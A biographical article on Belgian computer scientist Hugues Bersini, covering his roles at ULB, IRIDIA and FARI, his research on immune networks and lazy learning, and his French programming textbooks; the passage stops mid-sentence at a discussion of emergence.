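# Hugues Bersini, computer scientist at the Université libre de Bruxelles

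## Who is Hugues Bersini, and what posts has he held?

Hugues Bersini (born 1961) is a Belgian computer scientist and a professor at the Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB), the French-speaking university in Brussels. He and the engineer Marco Dorigo direct IRIDIA, the university's artificial intelligence laboratory. He studies programs that learn and networks of the kind found in living things. He has written more than a dozen books in French, most of them about computing, including programming textbooks and *Algocratie* (2023), an essay on government by algorithm. He is also one of the two scientists who head FARI, an institute for "AI for the common good" that ULB runs with the Dutch-speaking Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB).

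The term "complex system" comes up throughout Bersini's career. It means a system of many interacting parts whose overall behaviour is hard to predict from the parts taken singly, such as an ant colony or the immune system. ULB says its centre for the subject studies what happens in "systems composed of interacting subunits", with the life sciences as a main field of application. The idea connects Bersini's interests in neural networks, immunology, computational chemistry and the control of industrial processes, which might otherwise seem unrelated.

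Most of what is known about Bersini's early career comes from Bersini himself. The fullest account is IRIDIA's *Biography Hugues Bersini*, which carries his 2021 copyright line. FARI's *Hugues Bersini* has nearly the same text, and ULB's *Hugues Bersini* has an older version of it, so the three pages count as one source. He must have written the older version by 2011, because in it he "is organising" the eleventh European Conference on Artificial Life, which took place that year.

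### Training and first posts

Bersini received his master's degree from ULB in 1983. From 1984 to 1987 he was a researcher on a grant from the European Economic Community's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy. He received his doctorate in engineering from ULB in 1989.

The university library holds the record of Bersini's (1989) unpublished thesis, *La modélisation cognitive dans l'étude des systèmes homme-machines* ("Cognitive modelling in the study of human–machine systems"), which Jacques Devooght supervised. A human–machine system is a person and a machine working on the same task, and a cognitive model is an attempt to describe how the person perceives, reasons and decides while doing it. The subject is somewhat removed from his later work on learning algorithms and biological networks, though "cognitive sciences" has remained on his list of research interests.

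After the Ispra grant he joined IRIDIA. He gives no year, but the order of events in his biography suggests 1987 or a little later. ULB made him an assistant professor in 1992 and later a full professor. He does not date that promotion either, but it came no later than 2011, because the older biography already lists him as a full professor. The French Académie des sciences confirmed the rank in a programme for a 2020 colloquium, introducing him as "professeur ordinaire", the Belgian title for a full professor.

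In the 1990s he helped bring two conferences to ULB, the second Parallel Problem Solving from Nature, on algorithms that borrow from biology, and the second European Conference on Artificial Life. He co-organised three European workshops on reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward), which the older biography at ULB dates to 1995, 1996 and 1997. He also co-organised the first two international competitions for evolutionary optimisation algorithms, which search for good solutions by variation and selection. The first competition was part of a 1996 conference, and Indiana University hosted the second a year later. He later helped organise the fifth International Conference on Artificial Immune Systems and the 2011 artificial life conference.

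European money paid for part of the research. Bersini coordinated one project, FAMIMO, on the control of industrial processes with several inputs and outputs, and took part in two others, NEMORETS and METHODS, which applied optimisation algorithms to industrial design. He put his output at about 250 papers in the older biography and about 300 in the 2021 version.

### IRIDIA and Marco Dorigo

IRIDIA stands for Institut de Recherches Interdisciplinaires et de Développements en Intelligence Artificielle, according to SWARM-BOTS's *IRIDIA*. Neither its founder nor its founding year could be traced, and Bersini's own entry shows only that the laboratory existed by the time he took up his professorship in 1992. According to ULB's *Computer & Decision Engineering department*, IRIDIA joined with two other laboratories of the engineering faculty on 1 May 2006 to form that department. One of them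 works on web and information technology and the other on operational research, the mathematics of planning and decision. The three meant to pool their expertise, above all in business intelligence.

Business intelligence, which means drawing useful information out of a company's data, is also one of four fields listed in ULB's *IRIDIA*, the laboratory's description of itself. The others are swarm intelligence, metaheuristics and the foundational study of biological networks. Metaheuristics are general search strategies that look for good answers to optimisation problems too large to solve exactly in a reasonable time, such as planning a short route through hundreds of towns.

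Bersini shares the directorship with Marco Dorigo. According to ULB's *Marco Dorigo*, Dorigo received his doctorate from the Politecnico di Milano in 1992 and took a permanent post in Brussels in 1996 as a researcher of the FNRS, Belgium's national fund for scientific research. He works on swarm intelligence, which bases algorithms on the collective behaviour of social insects. In these algorithms, many simple agents follow local rules and together solve a problem that none could solve alone. He applied the idea to robotics as coordinator of Swarm-bots, a European project on robots that join into larger structures, which *IRIDIA, Université Libre de Bruxelles* dates from October 2001 to March 2005.

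There is no record of how Bersini and Dorigo divide the work of running IRIDIA. ULB's *Bioinformatics* page, which includes the department's staff list, names both under "Director", alongside Yves De Smet and Esteban Zimányi. They have shared the role since at least 2012, when an author's note in the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*, *Hugues Bersini*, listed him as "Co-Director". Their research fields suggest that Dorigo oversees the work on swarms and Bersini the work on biological networks and business intelligence, but this is a guess. IRIDIA's swarm robotics research is Dorigo's line of work, so Bersini's title of director is not a reason to credit him with it.

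ULB also does AI research outside IRIDIA. Its Machine Learning Group, under Tom Lenaerts and Gianluca Bontempi, appears as a separate member in FARI's *Our Story*.

### Teaching, consulting and spin-offs

Bersini teaches computer science, programming, web technology, business intelligence and AI at ULB's Polytechnic School, which trains engineers, and its Solvay school, which teaches business and economics. He also gives courses to companies. His main subject is object-oriented programming, a way of writing software as objects that hold their own data and respond to messages. The languages and tools he teaches have changed with market demand. The older biography lists C++, Java and Microsoft's .NET, and by 2021 he had added Kotlin, and Python with the web framework Django.

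He also teaches on the AI programme at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), ULB's sister university. The VUB Artificial Intelligence Lab's page *Hugues Bersini* lists him as teaching a master's course, "Current Trends in Artificial Intelligence", in each academic year from 2021–2022 to 2024–2025. The course takes place on ULB's Solbosch campus.

Outside the university, he advises firms on object-oriented software, business intelligence and data mining, the search for patterns in large bodies of data. In his biography at IRIDIA, he says the laboratory's research led to several spin-off companies, including Cluepoints, Tevizz and In Silico DB. These companies suggest commercial interest in the laboratory's work, but he does not describe his own part in them, and no independent account of their origins was found.

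### The Royal Academy of Belgium

Bersini is a member of the Académie royale de Belgique. The date of his election is uncertain, but it was in 2012 or earlier, because the 2012 author's note at JASSS already lists the membership.

His Class is uncertain as well. The Academy has four Classes: Sciences, Letters and Moral and Political Sciences, Arts, and Technology and Society. Bersini's home page, *Hugues Bersini*, describes him only as a "member of the Belgium Royal Academy of Science", which could be a loose name for the whole body. He most likely belongs to Technology and Society, the Class for engineering and its effects on society, because his known activity at the Academy has been through that Class. If so, he was elected within a narrow window, since the Academy created the Class only on 12 February 2009, according to the Académie royale de Belgique's *Séance de réception des nouveaux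 académiciens 2018* (2018). But he could also belong to the Class of Sciences, which covers mathematics and related disciplines.

The Gouvernement de la Communauté française (2009) approved the statutes that govern membership and has since revised them. Under the version in force since January 2024, each Class has sixty full members, who have the title of Académicien or Académicienne. A candidate must live mainly in Belgium, be no older than 65 in the year of the election, be able to attend regularly and have made important contributions in the field of the Class. Two members must nominate the candidate, with a note on the candidate's merits. The Class then votes, and the King approves the appointment. Bersini entered under earlier rules, when each Class had fifty seats, so the details may have differed for him.

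The Academy is a learned society whose Classes each meet once a month and hold one public session a year. It also advises public authorities, on request or on its own initiative. Peers elect members for their body of work, and membership gives them standing but no power over policy.

Bersini was one of three experts at the Royal Academy of Belgium's study day on AI on 24 September 2021, according to Isabelle Ferreras' *Royal Academy of Belgium*. The others were Carine Doutrelepont of the firm Doutrelepont & Associés and Benoît Macq of the Université catholique de Louvain. The Academy's Technology and Society Class organised the day, titled "L'Intelligence artificielle : avec ou sans vous ?" ("Artificial intelligence: with or without you?"). AI became one of the Academy's subjects that year under Ferreras' presidency. She had a new participatory format designed to bring science closer to the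 public, and this was the first study day in her list of initiatives.

Macq, Frydman and Bersini continued to collaborate, and with three others they wrote a short book on generative AI, *Face aux défis de l'intelligence artificielle générative*, which the Academy published in 2024. The *Member Academies* page of Euro-CASE, the European federation of engineering academies, lists the book among the results of the Academy's working group on AI, under the heading of the Technology and Society Class. This is the best evidence that Bersini belongs to that Class, though a member of another Class could have joined the group.

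### FARI

The same working group had links with FARI, the institute connected with the public side of Bersini's career. ULB, VUB and the government of the Brussels region announced it in early 2021. VUB (2021) said it would bring together more than 300 researchers on projects in the general interest, including transport, health care, sustainable development and public consultation on algorithms. It would have three hubs: one for research and innovation, a think tank on AI, data and society, and a centre where people could test AI.

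Ten research groups from the two universities are the founding members. IRIDIA is one of them, and the others include specialists in law, business and robotics. Bersini leads the Scientific Board for ULB, with the title of Lead Scientific Advisor, and Ann Nowé, of VUB's AI laboratory, leads it for VUB. ULB's research directory entry, *FARI*, also lists him as the person in charge of the FARI unit.

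His biography goes further and credits him with having "pioneered the creation" of the institute. The launch announcement mentions the two rectors, Annemie Schaus and Caroline Pauwels, and two regional ministers, Barbara Trachte and Bernard Clerfayt, but no individual scientist, so it neither supports nor contradicts this. His position as head of the board makes it plausible that he played an important part in the founding, but it is unclear how much of the initiative was his and how much came from colleagues at VUB or from the region.

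The firmest funding figure comes from the European Commission, which puts the EU's contribution to the project at €9.91 million from the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund. The recipients are VUB, ULB and the Brussels region's computing centre, so the figure should not be taken as FARI's whole budget or as a grant to ULB or Bersini's laboratory alone. In 2022 FARI completed four pilot projects, on simpler administration, animal welfare, employment and an AI strategy for Brussels. It has since opened its test centre, which houses research projects and an "AI Academy" that trains residents and public bodies.

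Bersini's professorship, direction of IRIDIA and role at FARI are confirmed only up to 2024 or 2025. He turned 65 in January 2026, an age at which many professors retire. His home page and the FARI pages still list him as professor, co-director of IRIDIA and scientific advisor, but they are undated. The latest dated sources are the Fondation d'Arenberg's programme *L'Intelligence Artificielle amie ou ennemie*, which lists him as professor, director of IRIDIA and Academy member for a public seminar in 2024, and a timetable that includes his master's course in spring 2025. Academy membership does not depend on a university post, and members who become honorary keep their title.

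## What did his research contribute?

The bibliography csauthors lists "at least 107" papers by Bersini between 1990 and 2025, far fewer than the 300 or so that he counts. Part of the gap arises because csauthors concentrates on computer science and lacks, for example, a control engineering article by Bontempi, Birattari and Bersini (1999) and a theoretical biology article by Hart, Bersini and Santos (2007). His figure may also include reports and minor pieces that such databases omit.

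Much of Bersini's early work deals with networks modelled on the immune system and with the control of industrial processes. The two subjects overlap because he hoped to design controllers based on the immune system.

### Immune networks

According to clonal selection theory, the standard account of immunity, the body has an enormous variety of B cells, and each type has antibodies of its own shape. When something foreign enters, the types that happen to fit it multiply and release antibodies. In 1974 the immunologist Niels Jerne proposed that antibodies also bind to one another, so the immune system forms a network that stays active even when nothing foreign is present.

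The biologist Francisco Varela developed a second version of this theory in Paris with the immunologist Antonio Coutinho and the geneticist John Stewart. Bersini began publishing with Varela around 1990 and names him in his IRIDIA biography as one of his main scientific inspirations.

Earlier models had dealt almost entirely with free antibodies. Varela and Coutinho added the cells that make them, as Coutinho (2003) recalled in *A walk with Francisco Varela from first- to second-generation networks*. In their model, a B cell dies if very little or very much antibody binds to it. As binding increases between these extremes, the cell first survives at rest, then releases antibody, then divides.

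Itaya and Uezu, in *Analysis of immune network dynamical system model*, set out the equations in the form that Bersini and his co-author V. Calenbuhr studied. Each type i has a quantity fᵢ of free antibody and a quantity bᵢ of B cells. The number mᵢⱼ is 1 if types i and j bind to each other and 0 if they do not. The total stimulation of type i is then

σᵢ = Σⱼ mᵢⱼ fⱼ

and the two quantities change over time as follows:

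dfᵢ/dt = −K₁σᵢfᵢ − K₂fᵢ + K₃Mat(σᵢ)bᵢ

dbᵢ/dt = −K₄bᵢ + K₅Prol(σᵢ)bᵢ + K₆

In the first equation, antibody disappears when other antibodies neutralise it (K₁) or when it decays (K₂), and B cells produce more (K₃). In the second, B cells die (K₄), divide (K₅) and arrive from the bone marrow (K₆). Mat (maturation) and Prol (proliferation) are bell-shaped curves, and Prol peaks at a higher level of stimulation than Mat.

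Bersini and Calenbuhr studied very small networks of this kind, using the framework from Varela's group. Two types that bind to each other oscillate in opposite phase, one high while the other is low. Three types in an open chain can also oscillate this way. But if the ends of the chain also bind, forming a triangle, each type would have to be opposite to two others that are themselves opposite, which is impossible. This is called "frustration". The triangle follows the open-chain pattern for a few oscillations, then departs from it and never settles into a repeating cycle.

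Itaya and Uezu checked this numerically and found that tiny differences in the starting state grew exponentially, which makes the motion chaotic in the strict sense. The chaos survived when they varied the connection strengths at random around 1 and when they replaced the bell curves with simpler ones. But it depended on how strong the binding was. When they scaled all the connections below about 0.4, the antibodies died out, and at about 1.7 a regular cycle replaced the chaos. Bersini applied the idea to neural networks in papers from 1998 and 2002 on frustrated chaos in small Hopfield networks, whose units feed back on one another and can store memories.

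The equations leave out one thing that Varela's group cared about a great deal. The term K₆ only tops up types that are already there, whereas real bone marrow keeps producing cells with new shapes. Whether the network recruits a newcomer depends on how well the antibodies already in circulation bind to it. So the list of variables changes as well as their values, and the group called this "metadynamics". (Jerne was unimpressed. According to Coutinho, he remarked that the prefix "meta" had had a bad name in science since Aristotle.)

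For an engineer, this suggests a program that learns both by adjusting its existing parts and by adding new ones. In *Hints for adaptive problem solving gleaned from immune networks*, Bersini and Varela (1991) took a "largely pragmatic attitude" to the biology. They wrote that the great difficulty was knowing where biology should give way to deliberate design. In *The Immune Recruitment Mechanism* (1991), they turned recruitment into a form of evolutionary search. In outline, candidate solutions take the place of cells. The program generates new candidates and uses the scores of those already found nearby to decide which to admit. A new candidate needs enough support from good neighbours, and poor candidates are removed.

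Bersini applied the same pair of ideas to process control in 1992 and 1993. The controller adjusts the influence of its existing units, much as antibody levels rise and fall, and recruits new units when the existing ones are no longer adequate. This approach was attractive because the controller would be more autonomous, and its designer would not have to foresee every situation.

Bersini acknowledged that most of the field took a different approach from his. In *Artificial Immune Systems*, the proceedings of a conference they chaired, Bersini and Carneiro (2006) described two groups that had begun working on immune-inspired computing about fifteen years earlier. Varela's group in France started from the immune system's internal network. An American group around Alan Perelson treated immunity as pattern recognition, in which the system distinguishes harmful stimuli from harmless ones, and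 this view led to most of the engineering applications. Bersini and Carneiro doubted that the field had kept up with immunology. They invited four theoretical immunologists to debate, and about half of the 34 papers they accepted, out of 60 submitted, were about modelling.

The biology also had problems. In Varela's model, the response to a single invader spreads through the whole network, which *Response to Invasion by Antigen and Effects of Threshold* treats as a fault to repair. Coutinho and Varela themselves came to accept that clonal selection explains responses to invaders perfectly well, and kept the network to explain the body's tolerance of its own tissues. They found that natural antibody levels fluctuate, as the chaotic models predicted, but had too few measurements to draw firm conclusions. Coutinho wrote that the work reached what seemed to be a "dead-lock". Melvin Cohn, one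 of the four immunologists invited in 2006, called Jerne's claim that the immune system recognizes only itself erroneous (Cohn, 2015).

The idea has kept some followers. *Randomly Evolving Idiotypic Networks* (2012) notes that the network view always remained attractive to systems biologists. Capodieci, Hart and Cabri used the idea in *An immune network approach for self-adaptive ensembles of autonomic components* to let a swarm of robots change how they coordinate during a task. But it is a niche method that an engineer today would rarely start from when solving a classification or control problem.

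### Lazy learning and control

Bersini also trained neural networks as controllers and worked on fuzzy control, including in his FAMIMO project. Fuzzy control uses rules with graded categories such as "rather hot" instead of sharp thresholds. Neural and fuzzy control both normally involve building one model of the whole process in advance.

Lazy learning puts that work off. The program stores its examples and does nothing until somebody asks for a prediction at a particular point, the query. Bontempi, Birattari and Bersini, in *Recursive Lazy Learning for Modeling and Control* (1998), then proceed roughly like this:

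1. Find the k stored examples nearest to the query.
2. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to those examples alone.
3. Leave out each example in turn, predict it from the others, and record the error.
4. Repeat with more neighbours, and keep the k whose errors are smallest.

A constant model shows how this works, because its prediction is just the mean of the neighbours' outputs. Suppose the three nearest examples, in order of distance, have outputs 2, 3 and 7. With k = 3 the mean is 4. Leave out the 2, and the other two average 5, an error of 2 − 5 = −3. Leaving out the 3 gives 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, and leaving out the 7 gives 7 − 2.5 = 4.5. The average of the squared errors is 10.5. With k = 2, only the outputs 2 and 3 count, the errors are −1 and 1, and the average square is 1. The method therefore chooses k = 2 and predicts 2.5. The third example was near enough to be a candidate but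 apparently belongs to a different stretch of the curve. (k = 1 is out of the running, since leaving out the only example leaves nothing to predict from.)

Refitting the model for every omitted example would be slow, but for linear models there is an exact shortcut, the PRESS statistic:

eᵢ = (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ) / (1 − xᵢᵀPxᵢ)

The numerator is the ordinary error of the model fitted to all k examples. Here xᵢ holds the inputs of example i, yᵢ is its output and β holds the fitted coefficients. P is the matrix (XᵀX)⁻¹, where X holds the inputs of all k examples. For a constant model, the denominator is 1 − 1/k. With k = 3, the output 7 lies 3 above the mean, and 3 divided by 2/3 gives 4.5, as before.

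PRESS was already known, but Bontempi and colleagues added a way to compute it recursively, deriving the fit for k + 1 neighbours from the fit for k without starting again. In the example, the mean of 2.5 moves a third of the way to the new output of 7, giving 2.5 + (7 − 2.5)/3 = 4.

Noise can easily distort a simple comparison of average errors, so Birattari, Bontempi and Bersini (1998), in *Lazy Learning Meets the Recursive Least Squares Algorithm*, also used a statistical test. Their program adds neighbours until the errors become significantly worse. To test this, it pairs each example's error before and after neighbours are added, randomly flips the signs of the differences many times, and counts how often the total is at least as large as the one observed. The toy example is too small for this test because two pairs allow only four patterns of sign. They also tried combining the most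 promising local models instead of picking one, and tested the method on six datasets.

One test in the 1998 control paper pitted lazy learning against Bersini's own earlier work. The task was to control a simulated bioreactor, a tank of water, nutrients and living cells in which small changes of parameter can cause instability. The controller had to hold the tank at a state that it would not keep by itself. It began with 1,000 examples from random inputs and added new ones as it ran. Every half second it:

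- simulated the next five steps with the lazy model;
- approximated the process by a linear one along that path;
- used the result to improve the planned sequence of actions, and carried out only the first.

Bontempi and colleagues reported that their lazy controller got better results than Bersini and V. Gorrini had obtained with a neural network in 1997. The network had ten hidden neurons, was trained on 10,000 samples and acted every hundredth of a second. The lazy controller started with 1,000 samples and acted every half second.

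That is impressive if it holds, but the evidence is fairly weak. The paper shows curves but gives no error figure for either controller, and the tank was simulated. In a second test, the lazy model learned a benchmark system from 1,500 points, where an earlier neural network had used 500,000, but the comparison was by eye because the earlier authors had published only a plot. The controller also treats each local model as exactly right, which Bontempi and colleagues acknowledged as a restriction.

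In *Lazy learning for control design*, Bontempi, Birattari and Bersini (1998) followed this up with one controller that uses a model of the process together with its inverse, and another that puts a lazy model inside a conventional self-adjusting controller. Bertolissi, Birattari and colleagues (2002) later combined the lazy and fuzzy approaches in a study of adaptive control.

This method has probably aged best of Bersini's older ones. Predicting from nearby examples and the leave-one-out shortcut are both still standard techniques. The method suits problems with few variables and limited data, like the benchmark above, where the model had five inputs. Deep neural networks have overtaken it for images, speech and text, because the distance between raw inputs means little there. Fuzzy control still has industrial uses but is no longer near the centre of AI research.

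### The 1996 contest

Bersini co-organised two contests, the first of which was held in Nagoya, Japan, in May 1996. It publicly compared search algorithms, in a field where researchers often tested their methods on problems they had chosen themselves. *Results of the first international contest on evolutionary optimisation (1st ICEO)* (Bersini, Dorigo and colleagues, 1996) covers two kinds of problem. Eight participants tried to minimise real functions, which means finding the input numbers that give the lowest output. Three worked on the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour through a set of towns.

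The contest had too few entrants to rank the methods of the time in general, especially on the travelling salesman problem. In contests of this kind, if entrants know the exact functions beforehand, they can also tune an algorithm to them, and a good score is then weak evidence that the algorithm will do well on other problems.

One entry used differential evolution, a method still in common use. Storn and Price (1996), in *Minimizing the real functions of the ICEC´96 contest by differential evolution*, ran two variants of it on the contest functions. The algorithm makes new candidates by adding the difference between two existing ones to a third, so its steps shrink automatically as the candidates get closer together. The contest format also lasted and grew. Ronkkonen, Kukkonen and Price, in *Real-Parameter Optimization with Differential Evolution*, tested the algorithm on 25 functions for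 a 2005 contest, using 10 and 30 variables for each.

### Gene data, music and historical records

After 2000 Bersini's papers covered a wider range of applications. Several concern gene expression data, which show how active thousands of genes are in a tissue sample. He co-wrote a 2011 paper on inSilicoDb, a software package that gives researchers access to expert-curated human datasets, and a 2013 survey of ways to remove "batch effects", the differences between datasets caused by how laboratories handled the samples. In 2016 and 2017 he published papers on recommendation systems that use neural networks to process a user's choices in sequence.

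His latest papers are just as varied. One, published in *Artificial Intelligence and Law* in December 2024, presents Ant, a program for annotating regulations. Ant is meant to help with compliance and takes account of the processes that the regulations govern. Another, from September 2025, returns to networks. It appears to be the same work as *Trade-offs between structural richness and perceptual robustness in music network representations* (2025), which treats notes or chords as nodes and the moves between them as links. The same piece yields different networks depending on how its notes are encoded, for example by pitch alone or by pitch, octave and duration. The study compares such encodings to separate patterns in the music from patterns that the encoding creates.

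His work with language models is easier to assess. In *Early evidence of how LLMs outperform traditional systems on OCR/HTR tasks*, Kim, Baudru and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 scans of 20 pages of inheritance declarations from the Belgian town of Nivelles, dating from 1921. The pages are tables with printed headings and handwritten entries. The models had to copy the text exactly, either from a whole page or from one of 283 separate lines. Kim and colleagues compared them with four conventional text-recognition programs.

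Without extra training, the conventional programs produced nothing useful from the handwriting. One of them, TrOCR, did better after training on up to half of the lines, but often repeated its training text instead of transcribing the image. The language models did best when the prompt included two worked examples. GPT-4o came first on single lines and Claude on whole pages. The two lead authors rated the whole-page transcriptions on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average scores were 4.06 for Claude, 1.53 for GPT-4o and 1.00 for each of the four conventional programs.

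The automatic scores were less clear. One of them, the character error rate, is the number of single-character corrections a transcription needs, divided by the length of the correct text. Claude's median rate on whole pages was 0.72, but Claude had often skipped the printed heading, which was the same on every page. Without the heading, the rate fell to 0.17, or about one correction for every six characters. Both models also read digits poorly, which is a serious fault in inheritance records, where a historian may want the sums above all.

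The study supports a narrower claim than its title. Twenty pages in one layout are a small sample, the human judges had made the reference transcriptions themselves, and TrOCR had very little training material. The comparison also left out Transkribus, a transcription platform designed for historical documents. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) cites the Nivelles result alongside a benchmark by Crosilla and colleagues, who tested language models against Transkribus and found no consistent winner. *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (2025), however, also found that language models can transcribe historical documents effectively, and called for a shared benchmark across fonts, layouts and languages. Much stronger models have since replaced the two that Kim and colleagues tested, so the advantage over the older programs has very likely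 grown.

Bersini is the fourth of five authors. Seorin Kim of VUB and Julien Baudru of IRIDIA led the work, and FARI was among its funders. The paper does not list each author's contribution, but the order of names suggests that Bersini's role was closer to supervising than to running the experiments.

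## How do his books teach programming and explain complex systems?

Bersini writes his books in French, some as textbooks for his courses and others as essays for general readers. He says on his home page that the textbooks have become "quite popular in the academic world". No sales figures or independent reviews turned up to confirm this, but the longest-running textbook has reached a seventh edition, and university libraries in the Algerian cities of Ouargla, Blida and Annaba list it.

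### The textbooks

That book began as Bersini's *L'Orienté objet* (2002), a course in object-oriented programming from the Paris publisher Eyrolles. Ivan Wellesz, an independent Java developer and trainer, contributed to the second edition, *L'orienté objet* (2004). By the fifth edition, Bersini's *La programmation orientée objet* (2010), the book had a new title and covered Python and PHP as well as Java, C# and C++. The latest edition on record is the seventh, Bersini (2017), though a bookseller lists what appears to be the same edition as Bersini (2019). Eyrolles also published Bersini's *Kotlin* (2020), a 188-page beginner's manual that he wrote alone.

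*Les fondements de l'informatique* is for people who use computers without knowing how they work. Its subtitle has changed with the technology: "from the bit to the Internet" in Bersini (2004) and "from the bit to the cloud" in Bersini (2014), both published by Vuibert, then "from silicon to bitcoin" in the fourth edition, Bersini, Francq and van Zeebroeck (2023), published by De Boeck Supérieur. The book goes from binary numbers through processors, networks and operating systems to the blockchain, and the latest edition adds the environmental cost of computing. Marie-Paule and Robert Spinette, who had both spent their careers in computing, started the book with Bersini and worked on the first three editions.

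Bersini wrote *L'intelligence artificielle en pratique avec Python*, also from Eyrolles, with Ken Hasselmann, then a doctoral student at IRIDIA. Bersini's biography incorrectly gives the title as "L'IA par la pratique". The first edition, Bersini and Hasselmann (2021), has a date one year earlier in ULB's repository than on its copyright page. The second edition is Bersini and Hasselmann (2023).

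Bersini and Hasselmann wrote their AI book because, in thirty years of teaching the subject, they had watched thousands of students choose the wrong algorithm. They blame herd behaviour, the easy availability of fashionable methods such as deep learning, and too little thought about the problem. To correct this, they take ten familiar problems, from sudoku to telling dogs from cats in photographs, and ask whether each calls for search, optimisation or learning.

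The first chapter applies search, learning and optimisation to the sliding-tile puzzle. The search algorithm, A*, explores positions, always continuing from the one with the lowest total of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. The learning algorithm, Q-learning, plays repeatedly to build up a score for each move in each position. The optimisation algorithm is a genetic algorithm, a type of evolutionary search. Search is the natural choice for this puzzle because the rules are known exactly and the remaining moves are easy to estimate roughly, for instance by counting misplaced tiles.

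The preface has a smaller example of search, from the film *Die Hard 3*. The hero has unmarked five-litre and three-litre jugs and must measure out exactly four litres. A program can represent each situation as a pair of numbers, the litres in the larger jug and then the smaller, and try actions until it reaches a pair that starts with 4. The puzzle can be solved in six moves by filling the larger jug first: (0,0), (5,0), (2,3), (2,0), (0,2), (5,2), (4,3). Bersini and Hasselmann give an eight-move solution and call it optimal. A search that tried all one-move sequences, then all two-move sequences and so on would have found the shorter solution.

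They also want to rehabilitate the early, logic-based methods of AI, which some researchers consider a dead end. They point out that people still rely on these methods when they use a route planner or play chess against a computer. Their argument is good for problems with exact rules but weaker for recognising photographs, where nobody can write the rules down and the book itself uses learning instead.

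### Objects and messages

In the older, procedural style of programming, data are separate from the functions that work on them. Any function can alter any data, so a change in one part of a large program can break a distant part. In object-oriented programming, an object contains both data and the operations allowed on them, called methods. A class is the template for objects of one kind. One object "sends a message" to another when it triggers one of the other object's methods.

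Bersini (2013) uses a traffic light and a car to explain encapsulation, the protection of an object's data, in *Introduction à l'Orienté Objet*, the slides for his ULB course. The light stores its colour as a number from 1 to 3. When the colour changes to 1, the light sends the car in front of it a message to change its speed to 50. The light cannot set the speed directly, because only the car's own method can do that, and the method accepts nothing below 0 or above 130.

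Bersini's textbook *La programmation orientée objet* (2011) teaches intuition before technical details. The opening chapter introduces objects, classes, messages and inheritance in an invented language close to Java. The exercises then cover writing classes, exchanging messages, encapsulation and memory use before returning to inheritance in depth and reaching polymorphism. Later topics include saving objects to a database and running a program across several computers. Each chapter opens with a dialogue between a master and a pupil, according to the publisher's description of Bersini and Wellesz's book.

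Another of Bersini's examples, a small ecosystem with a predator, its prey, a plant and some water, shows inheritance and polymorphism most clearly. If the main program keeps a list of animals and sends each of them the message "move" at every step, a predator that has spotted the prey chases it, while prey that has spotted the predator runs away. Polymorphism means that each class can respond to the same message with its own method, so the main program does not need to check which kind of animal it is dealing with. A programmer could later add a scavenger with its own way of moving without changing the main program.

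In Bersini's own design, both animals inherit the same method for moving from a general class called Faune ("fauna"), but each has its own method for one step of it, spotting things. Archimède's *Programmation Objet* uses the same ecosystem and describes the rules in words. Each animal sweeps its line of sight across the screen, fixes on the first relevant thing it sees, and heads for it or flees. The similarity suggests that other teachers have borrowed Bersini's example, although he and Archimède could both have taken it from another source.

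Comparing several languages helps students separate the general idea from the habits of one language. Bersini's *Corrigé des exercices de l'ouvrage « La programmation orientée objet »*, the answer book for the sixth edition, has many cases where similar code behaves differently in different languages. Suppose a program passes a bank account to a method that withdraws 50 euros. In Java and C#, the method works on the original account, so its balance falls. C++ copies the account by default, so the original balance stays the same. The languages also manage memory differently. If one object points to a second and the second to a third, deleting the first by hand in C++ can leave the other two in memory but unreachable. Java has a "garbage collector" that finds and removes such objects, so a student who knew only Java might never learn about the problem.

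### Diagrams for simulations

The ecosystem is also a small example of agent-based modelling (ABM), in which researchers simulate many individuals that each follow rules, and see what the group does. Most of these researchers accept that objects are the natural way to program such models, but they rarely publish diagrams of their software. In *UML for ABM*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*, Bersini (2012) urges them to use the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of thirteen diagrams for describing software.

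He is concerned that scientists seldom reuse one another's models. In biology, he writes, a realistic model soon becomes so complicated that other researchers find it easier to start again than to understand the code, even when it is public. He calls this "write once run only once". He had already proposed object-oriented designs for models of chemistry and the immune system, so the article applies an argument from his own research to social simulation.

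He recommends four of the thirteen diagrams. The class diagram, which shows the kinds of object in a program and how they relate, is the most useful of them. His example has a world divided into squares, or "sites", where agents move about and consume resources. Each class has a box, and the lines between the boxes carry the information:

- A line with a black diamond joins the world to its contents, which disappear when the world does.
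- A line from the site box back to itself, marked "1 - 8", means that every site has eight neighbours.
- The agent box has its name in italics, because no object is ever just an "agent". Its "move" method is blank.
- Two further boxes inherit from it and fill in the blank. A walker moves one site at a time, while a runner can jump over neighbouring sites and also consumes resources.

This is the same idea as the predator and the prey, and someone who cannot program could follow most of it. A second type, the sequence diagram, shows the order of events. The world triggers an agent's move, and the agent looks up a free neighbouring site through its own site, then changes location.

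Bersini wants people to use the diagrams lightly. He admits that he never draws by hand the frames for loops and conditions added in the second version of UML, because they are too intricate. He also concedes that simple examples like his may leave readers sceptical, since the benefit grows with the size of the model. The article does not test whether diagrams lead anyone to reuse a model, so his argument relies on his experience as a programmer. Bommel and Müller had already made the case for UML in *An introduction to UML for modelling in the human and social sciences* (2007). Siebers and Onggo proposed it again two years after Bersini, in *Graphical representation of agent-based models in Operational Research and Management Science* (2014), when agent-based modelling was still not widely accepted in their field. Many modellers now follow the ODD protocol instead, a standard outline for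 describing a model mainly in words.

One of the article's examples is a 2011 study of markets by Bersini and Nicolas van Zeebroeck, in which simulated agents produce, sell, buy and consume goods. In one version, the agents bid against each other in an auction. In the other, the program offers a buyer a product at random, and the sale goes ahead if the buyer can afford it and values it above the seller's cost. The price is set at random between that cost and the buyer's valuation. Over hundreds of simulations, the competitive market produced more total welfare but also much more inequality. The result holds for simulated agents with assumed tastes and skills, and is by itself only weak evidence about a real economy.

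### Emergence and life

Bersini has also written essays on complex systems for general readers. IRIDIA lists *Des réseaux et des sciences*, on networks, and *Comment définir le vivant*, on the definition of life, both from Vuibert, and a book on emergence from Ellipses. A system shows emergence when it has properties that its parts do not have. Scientists apply the word to phenomena ranging from quantum entanglement to ecosystems, and often a phenomenon seems to qualify only because an observer notices a pattern in it.

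In *Emergent phenomena belong only to biology*, an article in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, Bersini (2012) tries to take the human observer out of the definition. His argument goes roughly as follows:

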